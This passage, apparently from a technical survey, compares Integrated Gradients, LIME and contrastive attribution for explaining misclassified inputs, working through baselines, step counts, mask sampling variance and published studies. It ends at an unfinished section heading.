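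*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines only errors, made by small language models in following instructions, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks with software tools. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary much as a classifier chooses a class. The researchers found the first token where the answer went wrong, then used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, to attribute its logit minus the logit of a token that would have put the answer right.

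In one case the instructions forbade commas, and the model wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. AttnLRP gave high importance to words such as "not allowed" and "commas", whereas a plain gradient gave its highest scores to "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which described the topic and style. Across the four benchmarks, the most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token. Explaining only the wrong output token could easily miss this, because the problem is a lack of support for the right one.

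### The case against always using the contrast

A contrastive explanation sometimes adds almost nothing to an ordinary one. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of attribution for text classifiers, using layer-wise relevance propagation and two gradient methods. On two-class sentiment tasks, the two attributions correlated above 0.99. This is expected if the two logits are nearly negatives of each other, because the scores for the margin between them are then about twice the scores for one logit. For biographies from five medical professions, the rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 for the RoBERTa models but only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5.

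The two kinds of attribution were also more alike when the network was more confident. This suggests that the contrast matters more for narrow errors, such as generated images just past the border between two classes, than for confident ones. But this is a guess, because Eberle and colleagues contrasted the top prediction with the second and did not look at errors separately.

They also asked people to mark the words that explained a person's profession. People marked about four words when the question named an alternative profession and eight when it didn't. The models' contrastive and ordinary attributions matched both sets of words about equally well, so this result gives little reason to prefer contrastive attributions as more plausible.

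A contrast between the two classes can also hide a fault. Suppose a network recognises both wolves and huskies mainly by the snow around them. The snow adds about the same amount to both logits, so it contributes almost nothing to the margin between them. A tester who looked only at the margin would miss that the network barely uses the animal.

The foil can also be hard to choose. The true class is unknown when a system is in use, and the runner-up may be wrong too. Even when the true class is known, lowering the margin between 9 and 5 won't correct the answer if 3 then scores highest. The problem is worse for language models because there are so many possible tokens. Tan and colleagues found usable pairs for only 17% to 41% of the failures, mostly because they couldn't find a replacement token that led the model back to a correct answer. In a check on 12 failures, switching to another plausible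 replacement kept about 7.5 of the top 10 supporting tokens on average.

For a misclassified image with a reliable label, a tester can avoid most of these problems by computing the wrong-class and right-class logit heatmaps with identical settings and keeping both alongside their difference. The difference alone gives region B a score of 1.2. The separate heatmaps show that 0.9 of this is support for the wrong class and 0.3 is evidence against the right one.

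## When does the mathematics require the two methods to agree?

Integrated Gradients and LIME must give each region the same score when the output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each region, and the two runs use matching settings. Both runs must explain the same target, score the same regions and use the same image to represent missing information (the baseline in Integrated Gradients, the fill in LIME). LIME must also fit its linear model without the ridge penalty.

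To see why, write the output as

f(x) = h₁(region 1) + h₂(region 2) + …

where each h depends only on the pixels in its own region. Replacing the fill in region j with the actual pixels changes the output by Δⱼ = hⱼ(actual pixels) − hⱼ(fill), whether the other regions are on or off. The outputs that LIME records therefore equal a constant plus the Δs of the regions left on. A linear model fits them perfectly, so least squares recovers each Δⱼ exactly, whatever the weights, once there are enough different masks to separate the regions. In Integrated Gradients, each pixel's gradient comes only from its own region's h. Completeness then applies to each region separately, and the pixel scores in region j also add up to Δⱼ.

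Only interactions between pixels in different superpixels can break this agreement, so the methods have fewer ways to differ when the superpixels are larger. If one superpixel covered the whole image, both methods would score it f(x) − f(fill) for any smooth network.

Even for a linear model, the two methods can disagree if LIME's fill differs from the Integrated Gradients baseline. Suppose a region has 100 pixels with an average brightness of 0.6, and each pixel adds 0.01 times its brightness to the margin. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the region 0.6. For a linear model, Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME's score is the sum, over the region's pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel's value and its fill. By default the fill is the region's average colour, so here the differences cancel and the region scores 0, even if its pixels vary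 a lot. Integrated Gradients would also give 0 if it used LIME's filled picture as its baseline. The ridge penalty has a much smaller effect. With 1,000 masks and about 60 superpixels, it shrinks each coefficient by only about 1%.

### Adding pixel scores or averaging them

LIME's score describes the effect of a whole region, so the comparable number is the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores over the region's pixels and colour channels. Averaging the scores instead can change the ranking. Suppose a large region has 200 pixels that score 0.003 each, and a small one has 20 pixels that score 0.02 each. The large region has the higher sum, 0.60 against 0.40, but the small one has the higher average.

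According to Sarpong and Commey, XRAI, a region-based version of Integrated Gradients, divides each region's summed attribution by its area. Because of this averaging, its ranking could differ from LIME's even for a perfectly additive network. Averaging is still useful for finding small regions with a concentrated effect.

Summing absolute values causes a different problem, because opposite scores no longer cancel. If one pixel scores +0.5 and its neighbour −0.5, their absolute values add up to 1, even though switching both off together leaves an additive model's output unchanged.

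### What LIME converges to

Real networks are rarely sums over regions. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME computes for any model whose output is bounded, if the fit has no penalty. As the number of random masks grows, the score of region j settles on

βⱼ = [σ₁E(πf) + σ₂E(πzⱼf) + σ₃ Σₖ≠ⱼ E(πzₖf)] / c

Here E is the average over all random masks, f is the output for a mask, π is that mask's weight, and zⱼ is 1 if the mask leaves region j on and 0 otherwise. The numbers σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and c depend on the number of superpixels and how quickly the weights fall off, but not on the network. If all masks have equal weight, the formula reduces to the average output with region j on minus the average output with it off, as in the earlier two-region example.

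The theorem guarantees very little about a LIME run with the usual 1,000 masks. The number of masks it requires grows with d⁷ × e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν, the width of the weighting function, is 0.25 by default. For 60 superpixels, this factor alone is about 10⁴⁰. Convergence may be much faster in practice. When the researchers ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit, using 1,000 masks each time, the scores matched their predictions well.

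The link to Integrated Gradients comes from replacing the network with a linear model. The obvious choice is the gradient at the image, but it may have saturated. Garreau and Mardaoui instead average the gradient along the straight line between LIME's filled picture and the image. Putting these averages into their formula for linear models gives

βⱼ ≈ Σ (pixel value − fill value) × (average gradient), summed over the pixels of region j

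This is the Integrated Gradients score summed over the superpixel. For a nonlinear network, the replacement is only an approximation, supported by experiments rather than a proof.

They tested it on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 1,000 larger photographs from the ImageNet challenge. Both methods targeted the network's top class and used LIME's fill. They compared each method's five highest-scoring superpixels using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of superpixels two lists share by the number of distinct superpixels across the two lists. Lists that share three of their five superpixels score 3/7, or 0.43. Two lists chosen at random from 60 superpixels would score about 0.05 on average.

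| Network | Images | Layers | Jaccard index, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Small network | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Small network | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Small network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 |

Agreement fell as the networks got deeper, although the images also differed between the 0.71 and 0.43 results. Even where the lists overlapped, the scores were often quite different.

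The first row also provides some evidence about errors, though the researchers did not report them separately. That network was right only 35% of the time, so it probably misclassified about 650 of the 1,000 images. Even if every disagreement fell on a misclassified image, the average index for those images would still be about 0.98. A wrong answer therefore doesn't by itself make the methods disagree. But this network was unusually simple, and the result may not hold for the errors of a good classifier.

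The approximation fails for functions whose output changes only in jumps. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, has a gradient of 0 almost everywhere. Integrated Gradients therefore gives every pixel a score of 0, while LIME can still detect changes in the output.

### How interactions break the agreement

Consider a function of four regions, each black (0) or white (1) at the ends of the path:

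f = x₁x₂x₃ + 0.3x₄

The image is all white, and both methods use black for missing regions. On the line from black to white, every region has the same value α, so the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂x₃ = α², which averages 1/3 as α goes from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients therefore assigns 1/3 to each of the first three regions and 0.3 to x₄.

x₁ affects the output only when x₂ and x₃ are both on, which happens in a quarter of the masks. LIME with equal weights and no penalty therefore gives each of the first three regions 1/4, while x₄ still gets 0.3. LIME thus ranks x₄ first, whereas Integrated Gradients ranks it last.

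The gap widens as the product includes more regions. Garreau and Mardaoui derive the same pattern for LIME using a detector that activates only when every part of a shape is lit. If p superpixels contain parts of the shape, LIME gives each one a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1).

| Regions multiplied together | Integrated Gradients, each | LIME with equal weights, each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
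| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 |

Regions that work together in large groups therefore tend to drop in LIME's ranking relative to a region with a modest effect of its own. LIME's default weights reduce this drop in an image with few regions. With four regions, they raise the first three scores to about 0.45 and x₄'s to 0.32, so LIME's ranking matches that of Integrated Gradients. With 60 superpixels, the first three score about 0.26 and x₄ still ranks highest.

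Suppose the margin is f − 0.5. Subtracting a constant changes neither method's scores. The white image has a margin of 0.8, so the network misclassifies it. Blacking out x₄, which LIME ranks first under equal weights, leaves a margin of 0.5, and the error remains. Blacking out any one of the other three lowers the margin to −0.2 and corrects the error. In the earlier two-region example, however, removing LIME's top region corrected the error, so this result doesn't make Integrated Gradients the better method in general.

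### Two approximations of the same network

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general account of such differences. They show that eight attribution methods, including these two, all fit a simple model g to the network f around an input. Each method chooses the g that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

where x₀ is the input, ξ a random alteration of it and ℓ a measure of how badly g matches f. The methods differ only in the alterations and in ℓ. For LIME, the alterations are on/off masks and ℓ is the squared difference between outputs. For Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, the alterations are evenly dimmed copies of the image and ℓ compares slopes. The constant slope that best matches a varying one, in squared distance, is its average, so the fit gives the average gradient times the pixel's value. This is the Integrated Gradients formula.

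"Which Explanation Should I Choose?" proves a "no free lunch" theorem: a linear explanation can't be accurate for every set of alterations to the input unless the network is linear. However well the explanation fits one set, there is another on which its largest error is at least as large as the best linear model's worst error across all alterations. The theorem doesn't establish whether that other set matters in practice, or how much two particular methods will differ.

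By this account, Integrated Gradients and LIME are fairly closely related. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, both return each coefficient times the feature's value, whereas the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the coefficient alone. Han and colleagues found the same grouping in a network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries. When they replaced features with zero, Integrated Gradients and LIME were among the best at identifying unimportant features. When they added random noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. This was a regression task, so it had no misclassified inputs.

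Someone investigating an error has to decide which altered images matter. These would presumably include similar images that the network classifies correctly. Dimmed copies and copies with half the regions missing are not obvious substitutes for those images.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Agreement between the two methods would be less useful if neither could answer the tester's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limitation of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

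Their question is what happens when a feature changes slightly, for example whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the output. Suppose a user has to answer from the attribution alone. Let a be the user's lowest chance of being right across all networks where the output rises, and b the lowest chance across those where it falls. The theorem says that

a + b ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 1/2 + 1/2. The result assumes that the feature's baseline value lies outside the range of small changes and that the possible networks include simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

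The proof builds pairs of networks that behave differently near the input but get the same score. For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 0.8 and a baseline of 0. In network A, the pixel's contribution rises from 0 to 0.6 as its brightness goes from 0 to 0.7, then falls with a slope of −1. In network B, it rises to only 0.4 over the same range, then keeps rising with a slope of 1. At the pixel's actual brightness, its contribution is 0.5 in both networks, so completeness requires both scores to be 0.5. But a small increase in brightness lowers the output of A and raises that of B.

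The theorem as stated doesn't cover LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues list LIME among methods that don't satisfy completeness and linearity, and they test a version that adds small random changes to every feature. The usual image version instead switches superpixels on and off. With a black fill, it sets this pixel only to 0.8 or 0, where the same two networks give identical outputs, so the same masks produce the same LIME scores for both networks, with or without a penalty. Bilodeau and colleagues don't make this claim, but it follows from their construction whenever the fill is far enough from the pixel's actual value.

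The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might be better behaved. The same paper tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. The paper's version of LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to chance on the three image datasets. The tests did not separate the networks' correct answers from their errors.

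*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes more broadly that local explanations of a complex model reveal nothing definite about it unless one also assumes that the model is simple or robust.

The scores still have meaning despite these results. In an additive network, a region's score is exactly the change in the output when the baseline replaces that region. But the theorem shows that the same score can't be relied on to predict the effect of small changes to the input. For those, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on many altered inputs, which requires a lot of computation as the number of features grows.

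### Does disagreement reveal anything about the network?

The impossibility theorem concerns what a user can infer from one method's scores. It does not show that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey describe it that way. The networks in its proof are additive, so all complete and linear methods that use the same baseline give the same scores for them.

Their own framework is more useful here. It traces attributions to five choices: how the method defines a missing feature, what reference it compares the input with, what path it follows, how it alters the input, and what quantity it passes back through the network's layers. They conclude that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the first four choices, and that otherwise it "reflects the choices, not the model."

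The warning about default settings is sound, because the heatmaps can differ for reasons that have little to do with the error. For example, one run may use a black baseline and the other an average-colour fill, or one may explain a logit and the other a probability. But requiring all four choices to match is too strong as a general principle. Integrated Gradients follows a path and LIME samples masks, so the two can never share all four, and under this requirement their disagreement could never be fully informative.

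Integrated Gradients and LIME must agree on any smooth network whose output is a sum of terms that each depend on one region, provided both methods use the same target, regions and fills, and LIME's regression has no penalty. If they still disagree after enough steps and masks to make numerical error negligible, the output is not such a sum. The disagreement then shows that at least some regions interact in the network, even though the methods use different paths and alterations.

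An example from Sarpong and Commey supports the same point. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives scores of (1/2, 1/2) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0). They conclude that each set of scores is valid for its own baseline. The first feature's score falling to 0 is uninformative, because any feature that equals its baseline value scores 0. But the second feature's score doubles even though its baseline value stays the same. This couldn't happen in an additive model, so the change shows that the two features interact.

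The logarithm or softmax applied to a network's outputs can also create interactions. If the margin is additive but the target is a probability, the methods may disagree only because softmax is nonlinear, which is another reason to explain the margin. Even for the margin, disagreement doesn't identify which regions interact or whether the interaction caused the error, since the interaction may occur only in heavily dimmed or masked copies of the image. Agreement doesn't rule out interactions either. With equal weights, both methods give each region in x₁x₂ a score of 1/2, although neither region has any effect without the other.

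## How much do step counts, sampling and baselines change the result?

A tester has to rule out numerical error and mismatched settings before interpreting a disagreement between Integrated Gradients and LIME. Integrated Gradients scores depend on the number of steps in the sum, LIME scores depend on which random masks are drawn, and both depend on the baseline values used to represent missing information.

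### Steps and summation rules

The sum given earlier takes the gradient at the end of each step, which is the right-endpoint rule. Other rules take it at the start of each step (left endpoint) or in the middle (midpoint), or average the gradients at the two ends (trapezoid).

The earlier two-region margin, f = x₁x₂² + 0.2x₁ − 0.1, shows how much the rule can matter. On the line from black to white, the two gradients are α² + 0.2 and 2α². With 5 steps, the right-endpoint rule uses α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The average of α² at these points is 0.44, but the exact average along the line is 1/3, so both scores are too high.

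| Rule | Steps | First region | Second region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right endpoint | 5 | 0.640 | 0.880 | 1.520 |
| Left endpoint | 5 | 0.440 | 0.480 | 0.920 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 0.530 | 0.660 | 1.190 |
| Trapezoid | 5 | 0.540 | 0.680 | 1.220 |
| Right endpoint | 50 | 0.543 | 0.687 | 1.230 |
| Exact integral | – | 0.533 | 0.667 | 1.200 |

Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of the endpoint rules. When the gradient changes smoothly, doubling them cuts the error of the midpoint and trapezoid rules to about a quarter. That is why 5 midpoint steps come closer here than 50 right-endpoint steps. The advantage may be smaller in a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps along the path.

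The second region scores higher in every row of the table, but a very coarse sum can reverse the order. With three left-endpoint steps, the first region scores 0.385 and the second scores 0.370.

### What the completeness gap can detect

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′). With 5 right-endpoint steps, the gap is 0.32, or 27% of the correct total. With 50 steps, it is 0.03, or 2.5%, within the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

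*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a smooth function and the right-endpoint rule, the gap equals the sum of the numerical integration errors across all features. The gap is therefore an exact check on the total but a weaker check on the individual scores, because a positive error in one can cancel a negative error in another.

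Suppose the margin is x₁² − x₂² + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two regions, and the image is white (both 1) and the baseline black (both 0). The exact Integrated Gradients scores are 1 for the first region and 0 for the second. Five right-endpoint steps give 1.2 and −0.2, and a single step gives 2 and −1. Both pairs add up to 1, which is the difference in margin between the image and the baseline, so the gap is zero in both cases even though the scores are wrong.

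A better check is to double the number of steps and compare each score with its previous value. Here, going from 5 steps to 10 changes the scores from 1.2 and −0.2 to 1.1 and −0.1, so the approximation hasn't converged.

The 5% rule can also mislead when the target is a margin, because the baseline's margin may be close to the image's. If the margins are 0.80 and 0.78, the scores must add up to 0.02, and a gap of only 0.001 reaches the limit. Regions with large scores of opposite sign could then fail the test even if each score is accurate to within 1%. Comparing the gap with the largest regional scores makes more sense in this case.

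### Step counts on real networks

In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) measured the gap on about 40,000 photographs that the image network InceptionV3 classified correctly. They also tested two variants: Blur IG, which starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it, and Guided IG, which chooses its path to avoid steep gradients. The table gives the gap as a share of F(x) − F(x′).

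| Method | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 37% | 17% | 7% |
| Integrated Gradients, optimised steps | 40% | 22% | 12% | 7% |
| Blur IG | 89% | 55% | 27% | 11% |
| Guided IG | 79% | 79% | 73% | 61% |

Even with 128 steps, the gap for ordinary Integrated Gradients exceeded 5%. The errors in individual pixels were probably larger, since Swain and Singhi point out that the gap is only a lower bound on the total error.

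Garreau and Mardaoui compared the two methods using 20 steps for Integrated Gradients. Overlap with LIME was lowest on InceptionV3, with a Jaccard index of 0.35. Part of that disagreement could be numerical error. It is hard to tell how much, because they started the path from LIME's filled picture instead of a black image, and the gradients may change more slowly along that path.

The "optimised steps" in the table are unevenly spaced. Swain and Singhi used 200 images to estimate how quickly the gradients change at each point of the path, then chose the points that minimise an upper bound on the error. Each step's contribution to this bound is about half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the step's length, so the steps should be short where the gradient changes quickly. For InceptionV3, the gradient changes quickly about a tenth of the way from black to the full image, when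 the picture becomes bright enough for the network to respond to it. Sixteen evenly spaced steps put only one or two points in that part of the path.

Better placement helps most when there are few steps. At 128 steps, it lowered the gap only from 6.6% to 6.5%. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates steps where the network makes its decision, and reports that this had only a minor effect on ordinary Integrated Gradients. Someone explaining a single error can usually run a few hundred evenly spaced steps, which is simpler than optimising their placement. Swain and Singhi mention an exact method for networks built only from piecewise linear operations, but it takes around 14,000 gradient computations per image on large models.

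*IDGI* (2023) argues that each step of the Integrated Gradients sum adds noise to the explanation, separately from any numerical error. If this is right, some of the speckle in the heatmap would remain no matter how many steps are used.

### What stands in for missing information

A black baseline can't blame a missing pen stroke, because pixels that are already black score 0. The earlier example had a 5 without its tail and a margin for "9" of

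0.2 + 0.6 × (brightness of the loop) − 2 × (brightness of the corner)

where the loop is white and the corner, where the tail should be, is black. The table shows the scores for six reference pictures. The brightness values for the blurred copy and the average 5 are invented. Because the margin is linear, LIME without a penalty gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients if it uses the same picture as its fill.

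| Reference picture | Loop in reference | Corner in reference | Loop's score | Corner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| White | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Average "5" from the training set | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Each region's average colour (LIME's default) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

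A positive score for the corner means that its emptiness supports the 9. With a black baseline, the corner scores 0 because it is already black. A white baseline gives the corner a positive score but gives the loop 0, because the loop is already white. A mid-grey baseline gives both a nonzero score, although a uniformly grey square looks nothing like the digits the network was trained on. LIME's default fill is the least useful here, because each region has a uniform colour and filling it changes nothing.

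With the blurred copy, the corner gets a nonzero score only because blurring spread some light into it from a neighbouring stroke. If the tail belongs in a spot far from any other stroke, the corner stays black after blurring and scores 0.

The average 5 seems the most natural baseline for this error, since comparing the image with it shows how the image differs from a typical member of its true class. But this requires a reliable label, and the average of many 5s is a blurry image that the network may handle oddly.

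Sarpong and Commey list a random training example as one of the common baselines. The user can average the attributions over many such examples, but this gives the same result as using the average example as a single baseline only if the network is linear. For f = x² at x = 1, baselines of 0 and 1 give attributions of 1 and 0, which average 0.5, while a single baseline of 0.5 gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

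Averaging over baselines also makes heatmaps smoother, which people may mistake for accuracy. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, averaged Integrated Gradients over up to 100 trials for two standard image networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They compared the results with gradient times input, a simpler attribution method, applied to versions of the same networks trained to resist small adversarial changes. With more trials, the standard networks' heatmaps looked increasingly like those of the resistant networks. They warn that this similarity could give users false confidence, because the standard and resistant networks behave differently.

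Changing LIME's fill can change which superpixel ranks first. *GLIME* (2023) compares LIME explanations of the same images under several fills, using the Jaccard index to measure the overlap of their top features. For the single top feature, the index is 1 if two explanations pick the same one and 0 if they don't. Its average stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 masks, so the explanations disagreed in more than 30% of comparisons. With that many masks, random variation probably explains little of the disagreement.

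### Variation from random masks

A simple formula shows how much LIME's scores vary between runs. Suppose LIME keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2 and gives every mask the same weight. With n masks, a superpixel's coefficient is then roughly the average output over the n/2 masks that leave it on, minus the average over the n/2 masks that switch it off. If the outputs scatter around the linear model with a standard deviation of s, each average has a variance of s²/(n/2). The variance of the difference is 4s²/n, so the coefficient's standard error is

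2s / √n

For s = 0.2, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 masks, 0.013 with 1,000 and 0.006 with 5,000.

Suppose LIME would give two superpixels scores of 0.10 and 0.06 with unlimited masks. With 100 masks, about 24% of runs would rank them in the wrong order. That share would fall to about 1% with 1,000 masks and almost zero with 5,000.

The formula assumes many more masks than superpixels. With 100 masks and 60 superpixels, the fit estimates 61 numbers from 100 outputs, and without a penalty the standard error would be roughly 0.06 instead of 0.04.

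The network always gives the same output for the same masked image, so the scatter s comes from interactions between superpixels, which LIME's linear model can't represent. LIME's scores are therefore least stable where that model fits worst.

Bansal and colleagues measured this variation on 1,735 photographs. They divided each into about 50 superpixels, ran LIME with five random seeds and compared the heatmap from one seed with those from the other four. The average similarity was 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50, on an index where 1 means identical. The heatmaps were much more alike on another measure, based on edges. The researchers attribute this to the superpixel borders, which are the same in every run. Comparisons of LIME heatmaps should therefore use one score per superpixel, so that the shared borders don't inflate the agreement.

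Changing the seed also affected standard measures of accuracy. One was the insertion score, which is calculated by adding pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and tracking the probability of the target class. For ResNet-50 it averaged 0.72, and changing the seed moved it by only about 0.04. The error in locating the main object averaged 0.30 and moved by 0.16. Heatmaps that highlight quite different places can therefore get similar insertion scores, so a stable insertion score doesn't show that the explanation is stable.

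### More masks don't fix a poor fit

With more masks, LIME's scores settle on fixed values, but those values can still describe the network badly. In the two-region example, LIME's linear model with equal weights missed the actual margin by 0.25 at every corner of the square. That gives s = 0.25 and a standard error of 0.05 with 100 masks. With a million masks, the standard error would be 0.0005 and the scores would be almost exactly 0.7 and 0.5, but the linear model would still be off by 0.25 at every corner. Removing this bias would require a different model, such as one with an interaction term.

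*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) provides some evidence that this matters in practice. Katakam trained networks on artificial tables with 20 features, used a known formula to determine each label, and derived the correct attributions from that formula. LIME used 1,000 samples and Integrated Gradients used 50 steps. The table shows the average rank correlation with the correct attributions.

| Task | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
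|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Nonlinear, few relevant features | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Interactions between features | 0.23 | 0.43 |

LIME did better than Integrated Gradients on the linear task and worse on the two nonlinear ones, as one would expect if its linear model fit those poorly. But Katakam didn't vary the number of samples, so some of LIME's error could be random variation. The comparison also favours gradient methods on the nonlinear tasks, because the correct attributions there are gradients multiplied by feature values. Those attributions also describe the formula that produced the labels, which the network may have learned only approximately.

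### Superpixels, kernel width and the penalty

Moving the border of a superpixel can change LIME's scores much more than those of Integrated Gradients. Suppose the margin is the product of the brightness of ten white pixels. If they all lie in one superpixel, both methods give it a score of 1 with black as the reference. If the border moves slightly and one of the ten falls into the neighbouring superpixel, Integrated Gradients scores the two superpixels 0.9 and 0.1, because it gives each pixel 0.1. LIME with equal weights gives them 0.5 each, because switching off either one makes the product 0. Garreau and Mardaoui note the same halving for their shape detector, even when only a tiny part of the shape crosses the border.

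Bansal and colleagues found that the standard deviation of LIME's average insertion score was 130 times as large when they varied the number of superpixels as when they varied the random seed. This ratio exaggerates the difference for a single image because they averaged the score over all 1,735 images before comparing settings. Averaging cancels out most of the effect of different seeds, but changing the number of superpixels can shift the scores of all the images in the same direction.

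Recent work still tends to measure stability with the superpixels held fixed. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares ways of dividing document images into superpixels for LIME. It defines consistency as the average Spearman correlation between all pairs of repeated runs with the same division. An explanation could be perfectly consistent by this measure and still change when the user divides the image differently.

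The kernel width (ν), which sets how quickly a mask's weight falls as more regions are removed, can also reverse a ranking. For the earlier function x₁x₂x₃ + 0.3x₄, LIME ranks x₄ first with equal weights, which amount to a very large width, and last with the default width of 0.25. As the width approaches 0, only the full image and the images with one region missing affect the scores. The scores then approach 1 for each of the first three regions and 0.3 for x₄, which are the changes in the output from removing each region alone. A small width therefore suits a tester looking for a single region whose removal corrects the error.

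A narrow kernel can't make LIME measure the effect of removing a single superpixel from a photograph with 60 of them, because random masks almost never leave the other 59 on. Reducing the kernel width from the default 0.25 to 0.1 mostly discards data. At 0.25, 1,000 masks carry about as much information as 960 equally weighted ones. At 0.1, they carry about as much as 380, which makes the standard error about 60% larger. It is better to remove the superpixels one at a time, which takes only 60 runs of the network.

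The ridge penalty's effect also depends on the kernel width, because the penalty is fixed while the total weight of the masks falls as the kernel gets narrower. With 1,000 masks, reducing the width to 0.1 raises the shrinkage from about 1% to about 14%. Using 100 masks at the default width raises it to about 7%. This mostly scales all the scores down together, so it affects their size more than their order.

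### Making LIME more stable

Researchers have been proposing fixes for LIME's random variation for years. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines LIME as stable when repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal explanations. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies random sampling as the main source of instability and says users often don't know about it.

Taking more samples should make LIME's explanations more stable, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, and the top five features varied between runs. The version of LIME it tested, like the original, first selects a few features, which adds to the instability because small random differences determine which ones are kept. The paper's own method uses a statistical procedure to choose the number of samples as it runs.

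No fixed number of masks suits every image because, by the standard error formula, closer coefficients take more masks to distinguish. With s = 0.2, distinguishing two coefficients at the usual 95% level takes about 770 masks if they differ by 0.04 and about 12,300 if they differ by 0.01. Finding only the top-ranked superpixel might take far fewer masks than ranking them all.

Each extra mask requires another run of the network, and *BayLIME* (2020) notes that these runs take up most of LIME's computing time. BayLIME replaces LIME's fit with a Bayesian one, which can combine the samples with prior assumptions about the coefficients. The paper compares the two methods' consistency using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement among repeated rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

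Greater stability isn't always an improvement. A large enough ridge penalty would make the explanations stable but uninformative, because it would shrink every coefficient to almost 0 in every run. A strong prior could have a similar effect by pulling every run towards the same assumption. *OptiLIME* describes another method that uses existing training examples near the input instead of random samples. It gives the same answer each time, but the answer may be poor where there are few training examples. This could be a particular problem for explaining errors, if a network tends to make them on unusual inputs.

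Changing the fill may reduce variation and make the altered images more realistic. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) tests LIME-G, a version of LIME in which a generative network fills the removed superpixels with plausible content. On 1,000 random photographs, LIME-G gave more similar heatmaps than LIME across five batches of 500 masks, with both 50 and 150 superpixels, though its heatmaps still changed from batch to batch. For the 5 without a tail, a generator trained on digits might draw the tail when filling the corner, which would let LIME detect that the missing tail mattered. But it might equally complete the digit as a 9, and the explanation would then depend on the generator as well as the classifier.

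### Do the settings matter more for errors?

There is little direct evidence on this for misclassified inputs. Swain and Singhi used only images that their networks classified correctly, as did Bansal and colleagues. Katakam excluded misclassified samples because a network may reach a wrong answer using different features from those in the formula. Comparing attributions with the formula would then penalise a method for describing the network accurately. Katakam adds that when a network makes an error, high scores on irrelevant features may be correct, since the network may have used them.

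Zohdinasab and colleagues ran each method 10 times on misclassified inputs without varying the settings. Integrated Gradients used 50 steps, and LIME used 100 samples for digits and 5,000 for film reviews. When they grouped the heatmaps of 250 misclassified digits by similarity, Integrated Gradients produced 44 groups every time, while LIME produced between 37 and 44. For the reviews, LIME produced between 37 and 39. The larger sample may have helped narrow the range, but the reviews also involved a different network and a different kind of input. The number of groups is a crude measure because it can stay the same while individual heatmaps change.

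The randomness in LIME's masks limits how well it can agree with any other method, whether or not the network classifies the image correctly. If two independent LIME runs have a correlation of r, the correlation between a single run and another method's fixed scores can't exceed about √r on average. Suppose the coefficients that LIME would reach with unlimited masks have a standard deviation of 0.05 across the superpixels. With a standard error of 0.04, as in the example with 100 masks, r is 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.04²) = 0.61. Even if Integrated Gradients matched those coefficients perfectly, its correlation with one LIME run would be about 0.78. With 5,000 masks, the limit rises to 0.99. A tester can estimate r by running LIME twice on the misclassified image with different seeds.

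## How much do the methods disagree in practice, and on misclassified inputs?

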